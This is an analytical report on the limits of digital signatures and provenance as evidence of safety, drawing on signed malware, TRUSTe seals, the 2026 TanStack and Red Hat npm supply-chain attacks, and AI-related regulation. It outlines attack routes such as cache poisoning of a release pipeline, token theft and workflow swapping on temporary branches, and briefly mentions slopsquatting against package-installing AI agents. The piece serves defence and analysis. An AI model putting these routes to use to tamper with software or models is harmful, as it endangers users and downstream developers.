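Many of the other 136 files had signatures that attackers had copied from another program. Such a signature doesn't match the file, so any proper check should reject it. To test whether a copied signature helps malware avoid detection, Kim and colleagues attached two old signatures to each of five known ransomware files. Thirty-four antivirus products that had recognised the original files each missed at least one of the ten copies. Kim and colleagues think this is because antivirus software uses signatures to decide which files to scan. Some of these products were apparently treating a signature as evidence that a file was safe without checking that the signature was valid.

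### TRUSTe's privacy seals

The trust seals that many websites once displayed show that a mark can become a bad sign even when someone reviews the applicants. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged up to $7,999 a year to certify websites' privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, reasoned that a seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. This is the same condition as a ratio below 1 in the formula for malice.

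Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a different email address into every form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed each site's downloadable programs on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

| | With TRUSTe's seal | Without it |
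| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to have it. One possible explanation is that certified sites tend to be complicated, and complicated sites can fail more tests. But sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and when he allowed for popularity.

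Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Dubious sites have more to gain from looking trustworthy, so they apply in greater numbers if the certifier is not strict. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves and earned its income from the sites it certified. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, according to a fact sheet that Edelman cites.

Edelman suggests that people take a long time to stop trusting such a seal, and sites to stop paying for it, because people go on judging it by its first members. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified by January 2006. (This is lower than the 5.4% above, presumably because it includes certified sites outside the popular half million.) Edelman had no old safety ratings, so he had to assume that sites that were bad at the time of his study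 had always been bad.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version of the study appeared, replying that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This could all be true without contradicting Edelman's figures, because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not forbid sites from sending hundreds of emails or offering adware, which is what SiteAdvisor tested for. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His study is therefore weak evidence that TRUSTe broke its own rules, but good evidence that visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were wrong.

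Only 3 of the 287 sites with BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal (1.0%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites, the difference from the usual 2.5% could be chance. BBBOnLine required businesses to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These checks were slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of the seals before it closed the programme to new applicants.

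### A signature from a known publisher

So far, "signed" has meant signed by anybody. If a user checks for a particular signer, such as NVIDIA, P(signed | malicious) in the formula becomes the share of malicious models that carry a valid NVIDIA signature. Attackers can't raise this share just by signing more models themselves, because they would have to steal a key or deceive someone to get NVIDIA's signature.

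Suppose the developer believes from experience that 1 in 10,000 of a publisher's models is malicious, and she downloads one from a mirror where somebody has tampered with 1 in 200 copies. If she doesn't check the signature, her risk is about 0.51%, nearly all of it from the mirror. If the publisher's signature is valid, the risk falls to the 0.01% she started with, plus the chance that a thief used the publisher's key. If that chance is also 1 in 10,000, her risk is about 0.02%.

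The signature has carried her existing opinion of the publisher over to this copy of the files, but it can't improve on that opinion.

The best argument for signing is that a signature goes with the files wherever they are copied, so a user can check it without trusting anyone who handled them on the way. Kalu and Davis use this argument to answer the objection that hubs and registries are now secure enough to make signatures unnecessary. They accept that signing can be redundant when a user downloads directly from a well-protected registry, which has already checked the publisher's login and encrypts the connection. But these protections don't cover copies obtained elsewhere, such as a company's own copies of popular packages, files carried on a USB stick to a network with no internet connection, or mirrors of Hugging Face models.

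Registries also have security failures. In 2013, intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby programming language, and its team had to rebuild the service and check the packages. In 2016, the team found a bug that could have let someone replace certain packages. Kalu and Davis's argument is sound for anyone who gets a model second-hand, though they don't measure how often signatures prevent such substitutions.

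They go a little too far when they apply it to AI agents that choose and install software. They point out that an agent could check signatures automatically before using a package, which would make it harder to impersonate a known publisher. But they also mention the danger of "slopsquatting", in which a language model invents a package name and an attacker registers it. The attacker can sign that package himself, and an agent that accepted any valid signature would install it.

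### When accountability deters attackers

Kalu and Davis also value signing because it makes publishers accountable. If a signed file turns out to be harmful, people know whose key signed it. In principle, this deters an attacker if the chance of being identified, multiplied by what he would then lose, is greater than what he expects to gain. An established company with customers and a legal address has far more to lose than somebody who opened an account this morning under an invented name.

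The Windows malware suggests that accountability has some effect. Most of the certificates that Kim and colleagues found were stolen, and malware authors would have little reason to use stolen certificates if signing in their own names carried no risk. The evidence on impostors is weaker because Kim and colleagues partly assumed what it would need to show. When a certificate named a real company that had nothing to do with software, they counted it as identity theft because they doubted that a malware author would reveal his own name.

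Companies that distribute adware, by contrast, often sign under their own names. In the 2014 data, one company's name was on 5,652 files that Trend Micro classed as malicious. Being publicly identifiable evidently didn't deter a company that expected no serious punishment.

Outright criminals usually use an identity they can throw away. Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, studied four leading sellers in the underground trade in Windows signing certificates. Trend Micro found an extended validation certificate advertised for $1,600. A new identity on an open model hub is free.

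In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how attackers keep a supply of such identities. They collected 3.2 million signed malicious files for Windows, the largest collection so far. Because every file was signed, the collection can't show whether malware is signed more often than other software. But the researchers found 3,484 groups of certificates in which each group apparently belonged to one holder, sometimes under slightly different names. One trick was to write "AppIe" with a capital I in place of the l. If an authority cancels one certificate, the attacker can switch to another.

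Recognised authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the 11,797 certificates they had issued that attackers used to sign malware. More than 91,000 of the malware files still passed Microsoft's signature check when Zhao and colleagues tested them. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, first detected the malware an average of 51 days after it was signed, or 66 days for files signed with stolen keys.

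When malware is signed with a stolen key, the signature identifies the key's owner rather than the attacker. Kim and colleagues emailed 23 publishers whose keys had apparently signed malware, and five of the eight that replied had not known about it. Revoking a stolen certificate can also hurt its owner. The malware in the Stuxnet attack carried the signature of the chip maker Realtek. After the attack, the certificate authority backdated the revocation to the day the malware was signed, which also invalidated the legitimate programs Realtek had signed since then.

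One defence against throwaway identities is to place little trust in new signers. When Kim and colleagues wrote, Microsoft's SmartScreen, which warns Windows users about suspicious downloads, required holders of ordinary certificates to build up a reputation. Extended validation certificates got a good reputation immediately, which may partly explain their price on the black market. Requiring a track record makes new identities less useful to attackers, but it also gives them more reason to steal established ones. In the TanStack compromise of May 2026, for example, malicious packages carried valid signatures from a well-known project.

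## The May 2026 npm attack, in which malicious packages carried valid signatures

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for building websites. Every version had a valid provenance attestation, which correctly named TanStack's source repository and its usual release process. npm, the registry that distributed the packages, puts a green check mark on packages with provenance.

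A writer on the blog Adventures in Nodeland sums up the promise of that mark as "you can trust these packages because you know who published them", and argues that the promise is hollow. The writer's example is an attack on Axios, another JavaScript library, in which the intruder took over a maintainer's logged-in session. If Axios had used provenance, the attestation would have named the right person on a malicious release, as happened in the TanStack attack.

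### How the attackers got valid attestations

TanStack publishes its packages through an automated pipeline on GitHub, the site that hosts its source code. When a maintainer accepts a change, the pipeline tests the code, builds the packages and sends them to npm. GitHub issues the pipeline a short-lived token, so it doesn't need a stored password, and npm accepts the token because TanStack has registered this pipeline as its publisher. The pipeline also uses its GitHub identity to get a certificate from Sigstore and sign the attestation.

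TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley wrote on the day of the attack, describes how the attackers got into this pipeline:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone can. One of the project's automatic checks ran their code before anybody had approved it.
2. That check shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the release pipeline. The attackers' code left altered files in the cache, and the attackers then withdrew their proposal.
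3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. The release pipeline loaded the altered files, so the attackers' code was now running inside it. The code took the token from the computer's memory and published the malicious versions.

The attackers didn't steal an npm password or change the release instructions. They used known techniques, including the cache trick, which a researcher had described in 2024. The official security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (OSV, 2026), rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10 and describes the result as malware published "under a trusted identity".

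The malware ran as soon as somebody installed an affected package. It collected passwords and keys, and if the victim maintained other packages, it tried to publish infected versions of those. According to SLSA, a project that sets standards for provenance, this worm reached more than 170 packages. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) lists several affected packages from Mistral AI, the French company that develops language models. These were client libraries, which programs use to call Mistral's models, not the models themselves. Intruders also used the TanStack attack to get into the GitHub environment of Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders did not reach customers' production systems.

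TanStack had no system of its own for detecting the attack. An outside researcher reported it at about 19:50 UTC, some 24 minutes after the last malicious versions appeared. The maintainers could not withdraw most of these versions because npm does not let publishers remove packages that other packages depend on. People could therefore keep installing the malicious versions until npm's staff removed them hours later.

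### The dispute over "Level 3"

Kurmi, whose company StepSecurity was among the first to detect the attack, wrote that the packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Several other reports made the same claim, so the attack sounded like a failure of the strictest kind of provenance in use. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2.

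At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package, and users can check the signature on its provenance. An outsider can't produce provenance that names a repository they don't control, so Level 2 is a good defence against impostor packages. But it doesn't require the service to prevent builds from interfering with each other or accessing the signing identity.

Level 3 adds that isolation. SLSA's rules for a Level 3 service forbid three things that happened at TanStack:

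- One build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to get at the service's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to influence the environment of a later build.

SLSA concludes that a real Level 3 service would have blocked this route. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but the argument is convincing because the first rule describes exactly what the attackers did with the cache. SLSA also admits that Level 3 doesn't stop a project from running strangers' code in a privileged check, which can expose passwords in other ways. A project on GitHub currently reaches Level 3 by handing its build to a shared workflow, so it has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

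The reports of "Level 3" were a second misreading, on top of the belief that provenance makes a package safe. People took a valid attestation as proof that the build service met a high standard. The attestation that Kurmi reproduces lists the repository, workflow, branch and build service, but gives no level. To find the level, users have to look into how the build service works, just as they have to look into a signer's reputation after checking a signature.

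Security specialists made this mistake, so technical knowledge doesn't seem to prevent it. Kurmi understood the main limit of provenance, and explains in the same article that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended".

The blog Patch Day Alert calls this kind of clarification useful for discussing the standard but notes that it "does not change the outcome for the packages". That is true for anyone who installed one, but the clarification matters to a company deciding what to do next. If Level 3 had failed, the company would have little reason to adopt it. Since the failure was at Level 2, moving up to Level 3 is a sensible response.

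### Whether provenance failed

The packages passed the provenance check and stole people's passwords, so someone who relied on the check mark to keep malware out could fairly say that the attackers had defeated provenance.

Security Horror (2026), a personal blog, takes the opposite view: "The provenance is true. The build is malicious." It argues that SLSA did what it was supposed to do, and that the mistake was the trust people based on it.

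This second view is closer to the truth, but it gives the attestations a little too much credit. They correctly identified the pipeline run that published the packages. However, each package contained a 2.3 MB malicious file that the normal build would not have included. The attestations also named a commit in TanStack's source code, so a reader would naturally but wrongly infer that the pipeline had built the packages from that source alone. Level 2 provenance can't rule out such a file, because code running inside a build can change its output.

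npm also promises more than SLSA does. In its help page npm's *Viewing package provenance*, the green check mark means only that a package "was published with provenance", which is accurate. But the page goes on to describe the public log entry behind the mark as "attesting an authorized user published the package". No authorised user published the 84 malicious versions. The log showed that somebody had used the identity of an authorised pipeline, which is all it can ever show. So provenance kept the promise in SLSA's definition and broke the one on npm's help page.

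### The Red Hat packages

Three weeks later, attackers carried out a similar attack on the software company Red Hat by a simpler method. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), they took over a GitHub account through a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma*, an analysis by the security company SafeDep, counts 96 malicious versions of 32 packages, all with valid provenance.

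These attackers had write access to Red Hat's repositories, so they could replace the publishing workflow directly instead of inserting anything through a cache. They created temporary branches (separate lines of development within a repository) and replaced the workflow there with their own. npm checked that the repository and the workflow's file name matched the ones Red Hat had registered, but not the branch. npm's command for auditing signatures then reported the malicious versions as verified.

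Anyone who read the attestations closely could have noticed the problem. For one package that SafeDep examined, the last clean version came from the branch "main", but the malicious version came from "oidc-4d5900f3", a branch that no longer existed. This made the attestation very useful to investigators, although it did not protect people who only checked that it was valid.

Red Hat removed the malicious versions and closed the incident on 17 June. It found no released product that contained them, because it used the packages only to build the web interface of its cloud console.

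A Level 3 build service would probably have helped less here than at TanStack. It protects a build from outside interference, but these attackers could change the build instructions. According to SLSA, Level 3 does not ensure that the source code or the build instructions were written in good faith.

### Which checks could have raised an alarm

Besides verifying the signature, users can check the details in the attestation, monitor how the package is published, or compare the package with its source. The table shows how these checks would have turned out.

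| Check | TanStack | Red Hat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The signature is valid | Pass | Pass |
| The build service is the expected one | Pass | Pass |
| The repository and workflow are the expected ones | Pass | Pass |
| The branch is the expected one | Pass | Fail |
| The run that published the package succeeded | Fail | Not reported |
| An independent rebuild gives the same package | Probably fail | Probably fail |

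SLSA acknowledges that a check for the expected builder would have passed, because the attack used TanStack's real pipeline. Oddly, new versions appeared on npm even though both pipeline runs had failed. The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so the pipeline skipped its normal publishing step.

An alert for packages published by failed runs would have worked quickly. By TanStack's timeline, the first run ended eight seconds after npm received the first malicious versions and more than five minutes before it received the second batch. SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours, but half an hour seems more likely because the outside researcher's report arrived at 19:50. The standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded, so they would not have given users this warning.

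The attacker could also have easily avoided breaking the tests. TanStack considers the broken tests lucky and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Rebuilding the package is a harder check to defeat. An independent party builds it from the published source on its own computers, where an altered cache can't affect it, and compares the result with the published package. This only works if the same source always produces the same package, which many projects don't guarantee. But the difference at TanStack was large. The download for one package that Kurmi compared with its last clean version had grown from 190 KB to 905 KB.

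### What GitHub and npm changed

GitHub, which owns npm, has made many changes since May. The table lists the ones that bear most directly on these two attacks.

| Change | When in 2026 | On by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A maintainer must approve each new version before people can install it | May | No |
| Untrusted checks can no longer alter the cache that releases use | June | Yes |
| GitHub's standard download step refuses outsiders' code in commonly exploited checks | June | Yes |
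| npm version 12 does not run a package's installation scripts without approval | Announced in June | Yes |
| GitHub's update tool waits three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes | July | Yes |
| npm scans new versions for malware before people can install them | July | Yes |

The change to the cache closes the route into TanStack's pipeline, but it would not have protected Red Hat. Requiring a maintainer to approve each release might have stopped both attacks. TanStack had complained in its postmortem that nobody reviews individual releases on npm, and eleven days later GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced that review. The maintainer has to confirm the approval with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, so control of the pipeline is no longer enough to publish a release. Dozens of unexpected versions waiting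 for approval would have looked strange to any maintainer. A malicious file hidden in an expected release might still get through, because the maintainer can approve a release without inspecting it.

Projects have to choose this protection, however. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that the moderate changes arrive automatically, while projects have been uneven in adopting the strongest ones. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) later recommended that automated pipelines only be able to submit versions for approval, and publishing directly now requires a separate permission.

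Of these changes, only the malware scan checks the package itself for harmful content. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm may publish a version, hold it for review or block it, usually within about five minutes. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* supports the idea but questions whether the scanner will be effective, because GitHub's existing technology let hundreds of malicious packages a day stay online.

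Attackers have kept getting valid provenance. A month after the scanning began, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid attestations. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another such package. In October, Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026) reported a weakness in trusted publishing itself.

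These cases affect the odds formula because they raise the share of malicious packages that carry a known publisher's signature. Nobody has counted the clean releases the same publishers made in that time, so the size of the effect is unknown. For a popular project with thousands of clean releases, a valid attestation may still be good evidence that a package did not come from an impostor.

The explanation of the check mark seems to have changed less than the systems behind it. In August, after both attacks, npm's help page still described the log entry as proof of an "authorized user". GitHub lists eleven security improvements in its review of the past few months' work, and none concerns how the check mark is explained to users.

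### What carries over to signed models

The attackers in these cases targeted packages, not model files, but a model publisher's pipeline could fail in the same way. If the publisher signs automatically at the end of training or packaging, an intruder inside the pipeline can alter the model before it is signed, and verification would succeed even for a user who specifies the right signer. Hugging Face's upload method for automated pipelines resembles npm's, so publishers who use it may face the same risk if someone else can run code in the pipeline.

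A company could also repeat the mistake about levels by calling its models' provenance "Level 3" just because the document follows SLSA's format. Customers couldn't detect the error from the document. They would have to ask which service built the model and whether that service isolates build jobs from one another.

The worm would spread less easily through models. npm packages could run code on installation, whereas a model stored purely as numbers runs no code when it loads. Model publishers also release far less often than software projects, so it is more practical for a person to approve each release.

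Tampering with a model would probably be harder to detect, though. Researchers recognised the TanStack malware within half an hour because they could see a strange file and read some of its code. Nobody can find a changed behaviour by reading billions of weights. Rebuilding the model is rarely an option either, because repeating a large training run is very expensive and may not give identical numbers. Rebuilding is more realistic for quantized copies, as Liu and Tsai's small test suggests.

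A model signature also cannot protect against malicious code in other software. The developer of the customer-service tool might download a genuine model, verify it against the right signer, and then install a library such as Mistral's client on the day the worm reached it. The library would steal her passwords even though the model's signature was still valid.

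## How laws, standards and purchasing rules treat signing

Companies often base their rules about which software to install on official guidance. The American, British and European texts described here don't treat a signature as proof of safety. They call for testing or other checks separately from signatures and hashes, and some state explicitly how little a signed record proves. The misreading is more likely to arise later, when people turn the texts into checklists.

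### NIST's guidance for model developers

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It recommends that developers provide "cryptographic hashes or digital signatures" for a model and its components, to help buyers confirm that software is "legitimate and has not been tampered with". NIST wrote the guidance to support an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but companies can still follow it voluntarily.

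A hash supports claim 1 on the ladder, that the files are unchanged. A signature adds claim 2, that a particular key signed them, and a certificate can add claim 3, that the key belongs to the named party. The "or" in NIST's recommendation obscures this difference, because a developer could satisfy the recommendation by posting only a hash beside the download. An intruder who replaced the model there could replace the hash too.

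NIST deals with the higher claims elsewhere. For claim 4, how the model was made, it recommends tracking the libraries and pipelines used to build it. It also says acquirers should verify a model's "integrity, provenance, and security" before using it, and "scan and thoroughly test" it for vulnerabilities and malicious content. That covers claim 5, that loading the model runs no malicious code, and part of claim 6, that it behaves as intended. NIST gives these checks high priority, but gives supplying hashes or signatures only medium priority.

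Booth and colleagues also point out that the guidance addresses only cybersecurity, and that organisations must also manage other risks, such as bias and privacy. A supplier could follow all the guidance and still deliver a model that gives customers false information about refunds.

### The NSA-led guidance on training data

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that whoever holds the original dataset should sign it and that anyone who later changes it should sign the new version. These signatures don't support claims 1 to 3 about a model, because they cover the data files rather than the model files. They can support part of claim 4 if the developer can also show that the model was trained on the signed data.

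The agencies want organisations to check data for malicious or inaccurate material "as much as possible" before taking it in, and to sign it when they take it in. The signature then records which version they checked, although the check may have missed something.

The guidance states the limits of signing most clearly when it discusses content credentials, which are signed records of where a picture or other file came from and how people edited it. According to a description it quotes, this information alone does not let anyone determine whether the content is "true". Likewise, a signature on a model does not by itself let anyone determine whether the model's answers are true.

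For models trained by somebody else, the agencies also say the developer should certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. This is a weak assurance, because a developer who never looked for compromised data could give it truthfully.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government wrote it partly as the basis for an international standard. The European standards body ETSI adopted that standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025 and published it as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. WiredGov reported in January 2026 that the UK code would soon change to match the standard.

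Both documents use identical wording to require developers to release hashes for the model components they share, so that others can "verify the authenticity of the components". ETSI's standard never mentions digital signatures.

This slightly overstates what a hash can show, because a hash alone doesn't identify the publisher. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* goes further and tells developers to use file checksums "to verify integrity and provenance". These official texts confuse claim 1 with claims 3 and 4, which is a milder mistake than confusing it with safety. A signature would serve their stated purpose better than a hash.

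Neither document accepts a hash in place of testing. Companies must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Developers must assess a model's security before releasing it, and companies that deploy it must test it again, preferably with independent testers. One of the guide's examples is a chatbot app much like the developer's customer-service tool. The guide suggests that the app's makers consult the model provider's evaluations or run their own, "focusing on your use-cases". The developer needs this kind of evidence for claim 6 and for claim 7, that the model suits her use.

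ETSI also warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after companies apply controls, and that developers usually discover poisoned training data after training, "if at all".

### EU law and American purchasing rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is a binding law covering hardware and software sold in the EU, though most of its duties apply only from December 2027. Manufacturers must protect programs and data against unauthorised changes and distribute security updates securely. Signing can help with both, but the Act's essential requirements don't mention it. The Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and a signature is not evidence that a product meets this requirement.

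The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties don't apply yet, and a customer-service chatbot probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act mentions poisoned data and poisoned models among the attacks providers should guard against, but it doesn't require anyone to sign a model. It does require the people responsible to date and sign test reports. Such a signature makes a named person answerable for a test, but a model's files can be signed without any testing.

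The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause on AI in 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the draft would make contractors disclose every AI tool they use and any modifications to models. It also covers political neutrality, data handling and the government's right to use the systems. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* describes a revised draft, which would allow incidental foreign components, such as open-source ones, if they don't introduce security or foreign-control risks. Neither law firm highlights a signing requirement. A signature could help a contractor prove which component it used, but the government would need other evidence to decide whether the component was a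 risk.

The table compares these texts with the ladder of claims.

| Text | Status | What it asks for | Claims this supports | What it asks for separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST guidance (Booth and colleagues) | Voluntary, July 2024 | Hashes or signatures for models, and provenance records | 1; also 2 and 3 with a signature and certificate; 4 in part | Scanning and testing before use |
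| NSA-led guidance | Advice, May 2025 | Signatures on datasets | 4 in part | Checks of the data, and certification by the model's developer |
| UK government code | Voluntary, January 2025 | Hashes for model components | 1 | Security tests and fresh evaluations |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, December 2025 | Hashes for model components | 1 | Security tests and fresh evaluations |
| Cyber Resilience Act | EU law, mostly from December 2027 | Protection against unauthorised changes | 1 | No known exploitable vulnerabilities |
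| AI Act | EU law, high-risk duties not yet applicable | No signature on the model | None | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems |
| GSA clause | Draft, 2026 | Nothing on signing among its main demands | None | Disclosure, neutrality and data handling |

### How "signed: yes" can become "safe"

Suppose the developer's company decides to buy a customer-service tool instead of building one, and its purchasing department asks for evidence that the tool is secure. The company and its auditor are invented, but real documents illustrate the first three steps.

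1. An official text lists signing among many other measures. NIST's guidance has 48 tasks, and supplying hashes or signatures is one of them.
2. Somebody turns the advice into a rule. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025), summarising the NSA-led guidance for clients, describes a company policy that "mandates provenance checks, digital signatures, and source authentication" for all datasets from outside. It lists screening for malicious material as a separate measure.
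3. Somebody shortens the rule to fit a spreadsheet. P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI*, a web page which matches NIST's tasks to another framework for supply-chain security, pairs the task on hashes and signatures with the label "Software release integrity". The label is handy for comparing frameworks, but it doesn't tell an auditor what to check.
4. The auditor asks the supplier whether its model is signed, sees a signature file and writes "signed: yes". The entry doesn't record who signed the model or whether anyone verified the signature.
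5. The auditor's summary states that the supplier meets all the controls on the list.
6. The buyer reads the summary as a finding that the tool is safe to put in front of customers.

Each document in this chain could be accurate. The buyer makes the mistake at the last step, after the details that might have prevented it are gone. Booth and colleagues try to prevent this by describing their guidance as "not a checklist to follow". That's good advice, but a company with fifty suppliers can hardly manage without checklists.

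A full assessment against the British code would be much harder to misread, because it would have to include the tests that the code requires. The implementation guide tells developers to ask their providers for evidence of compliance, so a signature alone should not be enough. Misreading is more likely with a short checklist, or when the buyer sees only the line about signing. There seem to be no documented cases of anyone going all the way from a signing control to a safety claim, so it is unclear how often this happens.

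Some trade journalism makes the jump easier. In an article on ETSI's standard, AI News tells readers that procurement teams "can no longer accept 'black box' solutions", and in the next sentence mentions the duty to provide hashes. A hash can show a buyer that she has received the right black box, but it doesn't let her see inside. (The standard also requires documentation, which does help.)

Vendors also link signing to compliance. Maruseac and colleagues begin their introduction to OMS, the open signing format, by saying that organisations want to verify that models are "authentic, untampered, and compliant with internal policies and external regulations". OMS can show that a model is untampered and help show that it is authentic, but it can show compliance only with a rule that requires nothing more than a signature.

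Further down, they claim more modestly that signing gives compliance teams "traceable metadata that supports audits and regulatory reporting". This is true and useful. If a supplier submits a test report that gives the model's hashes, an auditor can use the signed manifest to confirm that the supplier tested the same files it delivered. Without such a link, a good report might describe a different version of the model.

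The OMS developers also plan to let signers add other information to the signature file, including "compliance attributes". A supplier could sign a statement that its model complies with a particular regulation, which would make it easy to prove later who had made the statement. But a program would report a valid signature on the words "compliant: yes", and a hurried reader might think the program had checked compliance.

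HiddenLayer, the security company that helped develop OMS, likens deploying unverified models to deploying unsigned software, which it says "violates established security practices". Companies commonly require signatures on software, so the analogy is fair as advice. However, ETSI's standard requires only hashes, and NIST accepts either hashes or signatures. A compliance officer could easily misread the analogy as saying that official rules already require model signatures.

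### Official advice about the padlock

Security training had a similar problem with the browser padlock. For years it taught people to look for the lock before typing a password. On 10 June 2019, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns* that criminals were exploiting this habit (date confirmed in SiliconANGLE's *FBI warns that hackers are using secure websites to trick users*, 2019). The FBI acknowledged that training "has focused on encouraging people to look for the lock icon" and advised, "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon".

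The original advice was reasonable when many login pages had no encryption, but it got worse as phishers obtained certificates too. It told people what to look for, but many never learned what that sign meant.

Even the FBI's correction is confusing, because it describes website certificates as "third-party verification that a site is secure", which is close to the belief it warns against. A certificate normally verifies who controls a domain. The misunderstanding was still common in the survey that von Zezschwitz and colleagues published three years later. Their slides quote the FBI's advice alongside a PhishLabs figure showing that 82.7% of phishing attacks used certificates by early 2021.

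American government websites still tell visitors to look for the lock, but they word the advice more carefully than the old padlock training did. The banner on the web page for NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) says a lock means "you've safely connected to the .gov website". This describes the connection and names the other party. It works because only government bodies can register .gov addresses, so the visitor knows what kind of organisation runs the site. The equivalent advice for models is to check for a particular signer. Telling people only to "look for signed models" would be closer to the old padlock training, and would probably become less reliable in the same way as more attackers signed their models.

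### When a misleading assurance is unlawful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on deceptive commercial practices. It considers a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decision. An omission can be deceptive too, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone.

The FTC applied this law to TRUSTe, whose privacy seals Edelman had found more often on untrustworthy sites than on trustworthy ones. TRUSTe had told the public it re-examined certified companies every year, but in November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification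 process, and the FTC made the settlement final in March 2015.

The FTC's case was that TRUSTe had promised checks that it did not carry out. The FTC did not have to show that any certified website was dangerous, or that visitors had read too much into the seal. A model hub would run a similar risk if it marked models "signed and verified" without verifying the signatures. A case against a hub whose badge was accurate but widely misunderstood would be harder to bring.

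The FTC looks at the overall impression, so if a hub listed signed models under the heading "Safe models", the badge could still mislead people even though every signature was valid. When a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC also considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. The defence that "trusted" is a technical term would therefore be weaker for vendors who also recommend signing to end users and compliance teams, as Maruseac and colleagues do.

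EU law is more explicit about true statements that mislead. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct", if its overall presentation is likely to deceive consumers and affect their decisions. The directive also bans displaying a trust mark or quality mark without authorisation. It protects consumers, so it wouldn't normally help the developer's company, but a 2006 directive covers misleading advertising aimed at businesses.

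These laws apply to trade, so someone who shares a free model as a hobby may fall outside them. No court or regulator seems to have decided yet whether a model's signature badge misled anyone. TRUSTe's case and the wording of the EU directive suggest where a vendor's legal risk would be greatest, but a court might treat a badge differently.

### The case for a simple signing rule

Someone who writes purchasing rules could object that this caution makes a useful rule sound dangerous. "The model must have a valid signature" is easy to check because a program can do it in moments for every download and get the same result whoever runs it. NIST's instruction to "thoroughly test" a model requires far more, but two auditors could disagree about whether a supplier had followed it, and a supplier under pressure could run a few easy tests and call them thorough.

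The rule would also stop a real attack, tampering with models on mirror sites. Testing might miss this tampering, because nobody can try every possible question. If large buyers insisted on signatures, more publishers would supply them, which would help the users who do check them.

These are good reasons to require signatures, but they don't support the simplest form of the rule. The rule also has to name the expected signer, and somebody has to run the check. Neither requirement makes the rule much harder to audit. Even with both, the rule wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious packages carried the expected identity.

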